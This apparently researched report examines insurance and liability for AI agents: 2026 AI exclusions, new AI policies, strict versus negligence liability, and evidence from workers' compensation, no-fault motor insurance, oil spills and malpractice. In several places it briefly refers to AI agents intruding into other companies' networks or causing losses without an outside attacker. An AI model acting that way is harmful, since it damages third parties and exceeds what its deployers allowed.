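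The start-up Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that can block an action does not have to trust the client's account of its precautions. Harbor had raised $10 million by October 2026, enough to pay for only ten losses of the size assumed here, so it would need backing from larger insurers to cover serious harm.

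### AI exclusions and AI policies in 2026

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers often covered the risk without having priced it, which the industry calls "silent AI". Courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the policyholder's favour, which gives insurers a reason to be explicit. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026).

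The broadest exclusion, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes claims such as libel) "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, so the exclusion would probably apply to most current AI agents. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower forms. One removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the other for injury and damage from a company's products or completed work. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms.

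Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. The concentration of suppliers adds to the worry, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. But broad AI exclusions would leave businesses unsure what their insurance still covers. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

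Intrusions like those of July 2026 are more a matter for cyber insurance. Most cyber insurers have so far clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The insurer QBE said its cyber policies still cover an ordinary cyber incident that AI sets off. Coverage is less clear when a company gives an agent access to its network and the agent causes a loss without any outside attacker. Some executives were discussing exclusions for that kind of loss, and for failures of one model that hit many organisations at once.

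A hacked company's own cyber insurance may pay for the clean-up, and the insurer can then usually take over the company's claim against the developer. This could make developers more careful, because an insurer that handles hundreds of intrusions can afford to find out whose agents caused them, while a single victim with a small loss often cannot.

Insurers have also begun to sell cover for AI specifically:

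- HSB offers small and midsized businesses a policy for claims of injury, property damage, libel, copyright infringement and similar harms from their use of AI. Its partner insurers can underwrite limits of up to $100,000, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*.
- In April Cowbell (2026) launched a cyber policy that explicitly covers AI incidents, with limits of up to $10 million, for companies with annual revenue of $250 million to $1 billion.
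- In November Cowbell added a separate policy for small firms' liability for AI agents. It covers situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*.
- CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, following a similar move by Beazley, as McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*.
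- Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as models that perform badly or produce false information, according to Claims Journal.

These limits are small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war, nuclear accidents and failures of critical infrastructure, so businesses are largely uninsured against the worst AI disasters.

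The effect of an exclusion on caution depends on who loses the cover. A rich developer without insurance has to pay for harm itself, so it has more reason to be careful. A small deployer without insurance may have too few assets for liability to deter it, and its victims may receive nothing. Exclusions therefore do the most damage in small firms' policies, unless those firms buy one of the new policies, either by choice or because the law requires it.

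### Whether strict liability deters useful deployment

In the worked example, strict liability stops runs worth between $20 and $24.26 to the deployer, which would go ahead under negligence. If the deployer receives all the benefit, stopping those runs is an improvement, because each costs society more than it is worth. The objection that strict liability discourages useful deployment would then not apply to them.

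The objection is stronger when other people benefit too. Suppose a safety test costs $24.26 and is worth $22 to the developer and $10 to the public. A strictly liable developer would not run the test, even though its total value of $32 exceeds its cost. A subsidy of $10 a test would correct this while keeping the developer's incentive to test. Ramakrishnan's doubts about subsidies apply less to safety tests than to chatbots, since a government could pay for each test or commission it directly.

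Courts apply strict liability only to uncommon activities, which Shavell (2018) considers an error in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. The model of care and activity does not depend on whether an activity is rare. If AI agents become common, the total harm that remains despite reasonable care will grow, so controlling the number of runs will matter more.

Strict liability is also less necessary when the victims are customers who understand the risk. Shavell's survey shows that these customers will pay less for a dangerous product, so the seller already has a reason to make it safer. Customers who underestimate the risk will buy too much of the product, and strict liability corrects this by adding the expected harm to the price. When an agent attacks a stranger's network, the stranger has no influence on the agent's price. The case for strict liability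 is weaker for an accounting agent that makes errors in its owner's books than for an agent that breaks into another company's network.

Even for harm to strangers, strict liability can make deployers too cautious if courts award more than the victims lost. If a deployer had to pay $3 million for each $1 million intrusion, it would be willing to spend $100 a run on a check that prevented only $38.30 of harm. It might also abandon worthwhile tests. This is especially likely when damages include a multiplier for hidden harm and the court underestimates the detection rate.

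Strict liability for a new technology alone can also lead companies to keep using a more dangerous old one. Suppose that a car with a human driver causes $1,000 of harm a year, but its owner pays only $500 because victims cannot prove negligence in half the crashes. A driverless car causes $600 of harm, and its operator pays for all of it. A taxi company would save $100 a year by keeping the human driver, but cause $400 more harm. Applying the same rule to both cars would remove this incentive. Weil and colleagues would instead consider easing the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future driverless cars, while tightening them for AI agents. A company that wanted the lighter rule would then have a reason to publish how often its systems cause harm.

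## What liability rules have done to accident rates

Economists have tested the theory by looking at how accident rates changed when the law made someone pay more or less for the harm they cause. The evidence, mostly from workplaces, roads, oil tankers and hospitals, suggests that liability prevents some harm, but several careful studies found no effect. The largest drop in accidents followed a law that also tightened safety rules, so nobody knows how much of the drop was due to liability.

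### Workers' compensation and deaths at work

Until the 1910s, most injured American workers had to sue their employer for negligence, and many received nothing. States then introduced workers' compensation, which pays for medical care and part of the lost wages regardless of fault. Employers pay for it, usually through insurance, and workers gave up most of their right to sue in return.

Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal records of deaths at work. They examined how death rates varied with the benefits injured workers could claim, and estimated that they would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Higher benefits raised employers' premiums, and the resulting incentive to prevent accidents seems to have outweighed any tendency for workers to be less careful.

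The 20% is a projection from differences in how much the schemes paid, because no state in the study abolished its scheme. Places with generous benefits may have had safer workplaces for other reasons.

In coal mines, however, the economic historian Price Fishback found that deaths rose after the first workers' compensation laws replaced negligence suits. Miners worked in small groups deep underground, where managers could not easily supervise them, so making owners pay for accidents did little to make the work safer.

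Employers can also cut their premiums without making anyone safer. Premiums depend partly on the type of job, so a firm saves money by listing a dangerous job as a safe one. Makowsky and Bacon (2023), in *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, used federal accident investigations to identify risky tasks outside workers' official duties. When states raised benefits, making insurance more expensive, firms paid workers more for the risk of these tasks, which suggests that misclassification is widespread.

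Workers' compensation gives employers only a partial incentive to prevent injuries. A federal report published by the American trade union the Teamsters (2021) found that employers cover only about 20% of the cost of workplace injuries and illnesses through workers' compensation. Workers, their families and taxpayers bear most of the rest.

### No-fault motor insurance and road deaths

Between 1971 and 1976, 16 American states adopted no-fault motor insurance. Under this system, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, and victims can sue the other driver only if their injuries are serious or expensive enough. Careless drivers are therefore less likely to be sued.

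Researchers have disagreed about the effect on road deaths ever since. In 1982 Elisabeth Landes found that no-fault had increased them, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated the analysis with more years of data and got the opposite result. *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident* (Gallo, 1984), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found no effect. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001), published by the research organisation RAND, also found none.

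Two other studies found an increase. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, described one by David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss. The other is Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003).

| Study | Comparison | Effect of no-fault on road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Gallo | 16 no-fault states and 34 others, four years before and after each change | No measurable effect |
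| Loughran | Fatal accident rates in 16 no-fault states | No increase |
| Cummins, Phillips and Weiss | All 50 states, 1982–1994 | 5.5% to 9.9% higher |
| Cohen and Dehejia | States with no-fault and states with only compulsory insurance, 1970–1998 | About 6% higher |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Gallo's method could not have detected a change of less than about 7%, so it does not rule out an increase of 6%. An increase of that size would mean at least 2,400 more deaths a year nationwide.

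Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, so a simple comparison mixes the effects of the two changes. Earlier studies had missed this problem. Cohen and Dehejia separated the effects by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. When they looked only at the four years around each change, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance, but that test used far fewer observations.

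Cummins and his co-authors found an increase in deaths under no-fault only after they adjusted for speeding, alcohol, dangerous rural roads and the availability of emergency care. The actual death rate was about 15% lower in no-fault states than in the others. Overall, a small increase in deaths seems more likely than none, but the evidence is too weak to settle the matter.

Insurance may also make drivers less careful. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that road deaths rose by about 2% for every 1% of drivers who bought insurance because the law required it. But the compulsory insurance laws had no clear overall effect on deaths, possibly because people who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and drove more carefully to avoid attention. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum amount of cover.

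### New Zealand and Quebec

New Zealand in 1974 and Quebec in 1978 went further than any American state. New Zealand's accident scheme replaced almost all lawsuits for personal injury, and Quebec's replaced those for road injuries. Cohen and Dehejia cite studies by Ian McEwin, who found that no-fault laws increased road deaths in Australia and New Zealand, and Rose Anne Devlin, who found the same in Quebec. In 2015 the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed the evidence for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and described the increase some researchers had found in New Zealand and Quebec as "marked".

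These studies had few places to compare, and other things changed at about the same time. New Zealand lowered its speed limit on open roads in December 1973 to save fuel, four months before the accident scheme began. The lower limit probably prevented some deaths, which could have hidden part of any increase the scheme caused.

At first, both schemes also charged careful and careless drivers about the same. The rise in deaths may therefore have come as much from these flat charges as from the end of lawsuits. Road deaths are also weak evidence of how New Zealand's scheme affected the care companies take with their products or premises.

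### Oil spills after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act raised the limit on a shipowner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*. For a 50,000-ton tanker, the limit rose from $7.5 million to $60 million. The limit does not apply to an owner guilty of gross negligence. The act also required tankers in American waters to switch to double hulls between 1995 and 2015.

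Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, used the gap between these dates to separate the effect of double hulls from that of the rest of the act. They analysed spills in American waters from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, and the price of oil. The act's other measures were associated with 63% fewer spills of more than 10,000 gallons, with a margin of error from about 42% to 76%. When they included spills of 1,000 gallons or more, the reduction was 45%.

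Double hulls seem to have reduced spills further, but the evidence is less consistent. They had a clear effect on large spills in the annual data and none in the quarterly data.

The 63% includes the effects of liability, other parts of the act, such as the requirement to plan for spills, and anything else that changed after 1990. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) lists several such changes, including stricter checks by port authorities and by the societies that certify ships. The companies that hire tankers and run oil terminals had also improved their inspections.

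Homan and Steiner had no comparison group either. Spills in American waters had been falling since the 1970s, and large tanker spills have become much rarer worldwide. The Exxon Valdez disaster was so expensive and so widely publicised that shipowners might have become more careful without a new law. Homan had also worked for the Coast Guard, which enforces the act. The study is good evidence that the whole package reduced spills, but it cannot show that higher liability alone would have done so.

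### Malpractice reforms and patient harm

Many American states have capped the damages patients can receive for pain and suffering caused by medical malpractice. If the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful, harm to patients should increase after a state introduces a cap.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospital became more common in states that capped damages. It compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all introduced caps between 2003 and 2005, with states that did not. An early draft, which Engstrom reviewed, used 26 states for comparison and put the increase at 10% to 15%. The injuries rose gradually, and most were not fatal. The main doubt is that the figures come from hospital billing records, which miss some injuries. Something else may also have changed in the five states.

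Most other studies have found no such harm. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms. They concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced the amount of treatment without making patients worse off. In their view, doctors had been ordering unnecessary treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits. However, two studies linked caps to fewer accidental deaths, and another linked them to more deaths from medical complications.

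A hospital association funded the review, although Courtemanche and Garuccio say the views are their own. They also acknowledge that a study may find no effect because it is too imprecise to detect one.

The weak results are unsurprising because doctors pay for very little of the harm they cause. Engstrom reports that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six valid claims receives no payment. Fewer than 2% of negligent injuries therefore lead to any compensation. The doctor's insurer usually pays, and the doctor's premium rarely depends on past claims, so a cap on damages only slightly reduces an already weak incentive to take care.

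Changing what the law expects of doctors may matter more than changing how much they pay. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to examine both kinds of reform. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that higher legal standards of care led to fewer injuries to mothers and fewer preventable complications in areas where care had been poor, but had no measurable effect where care was already good. A clear legal standard for testing AI agents might likewise improve the least careful developers most.

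Some of the most favourable results come from limits on joint liability. The review counts six findings of better outcomes around childbirth after such limits, three of no effect and none of worse outcomes. This is probably because a careless doctor could no longer rely on the hospital to pay. Making AI developers or deployers jointly liable makes the victim more likely to be paid in full, but a small firm may take less care if it expects a richer one to pay.

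### Why the results differ

Liability seems to work best when the payer's costs depend on its own record. A large employer's workers' compensation premiums rise after a run of injuries, while most doctors' malpractice premiums do not rise after a claim. Cummins and his co-authors therefore recommend keeping no-fault insurance but charging drivers with bad records much more.

Changes in regulation can make liability look more or less effective than it is. Stricter inspections were introduced at the same time as higher liability for oil spills, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of liability. New Zealand's lower speed limit could have hidden a rise in deaths, which would make liability look less effective than it is.

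Potential victims also change their behaviour. A law that makes it harder to sue gives drivers less to fear from causing a crash, but it gives those without insurance more to fear from being hurt in one. Drivers also risk their own lives by driving badly, which limits how much any liability rule can change their behaviour. More generous injury benefits can make workers less careful, or just more willing to report injuries. Researchers therefore often study deaths, which are hard to exaggerate or hide.

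### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies concerns AI, and nobody should apply their percentages to it. The conditions under which liability worked are a better guide.

The largest AI developers resemble large employers more than they resemble doctors. They control the tests, and a company that pays claims from its own money bears the full cost of a bad record. Unlike drivers, their staff are not physically at risk when an agent breaks into someone else's network. Liability could therefore change developers' behaviour more than it changes drivers', although developers already have some reason to be careful because they have reputations to protect. Most victims can do little in response to a change in the law, because they don't know that an agent will attack them.

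Like doctors and drivers, many small businesses that use AI agents will pay a standard premium that barely depends on how they supervise their agents. If insurers set prices by type of use, some businesses will describe a risky agent as a harmless one, as employers do with dangerous jobs. Coal mining also suggests that making a deployer pay for an agent's mistakes will achieve little if only the developer can correct them.

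A liability rule's effect on AI developers would be much harder to measure than its effect on drivers. For their study of drivers, Cohen and Dehejia had 29 years of data from 50 states and the District of Columbia. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and they replace each model within months. They also sell the same models everywhere, so a law in California may change what developers do in Texas and every other state, leaving no unaffected state for comparison.

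Serious incidents are also rare. At the intrusion rate in Anthropic's first review, a researcher would need about 8.3 million runs before a change in the law and another 8.3 million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall.

The count of intrusions might not be reliable. Police record road deaths whatever the liability rules are, but if a stricter rule led developers to search their logs less, the number of known intrusions would fall even if the real number did not. A researcher would need records that the developer does not control, or a law requiring every developer to search the same way.

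Driverless cars are easier to study because crashes leave physical evidence and injured people make claims. In 2024 the driverless-car company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with those for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The comparison did not test whether liability had made the cars safer.

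Small businesses may provide the first good test of how liability affects accidents involving AI agents. Insurers need permission from state regulators to use the new AI exclusions, so businesses in some states may lose cover for AI earlier than similar businesses elsewhere. Researchers could compare how many agents the two groups use, how closely they supervise them, and how often outsiders report harm.
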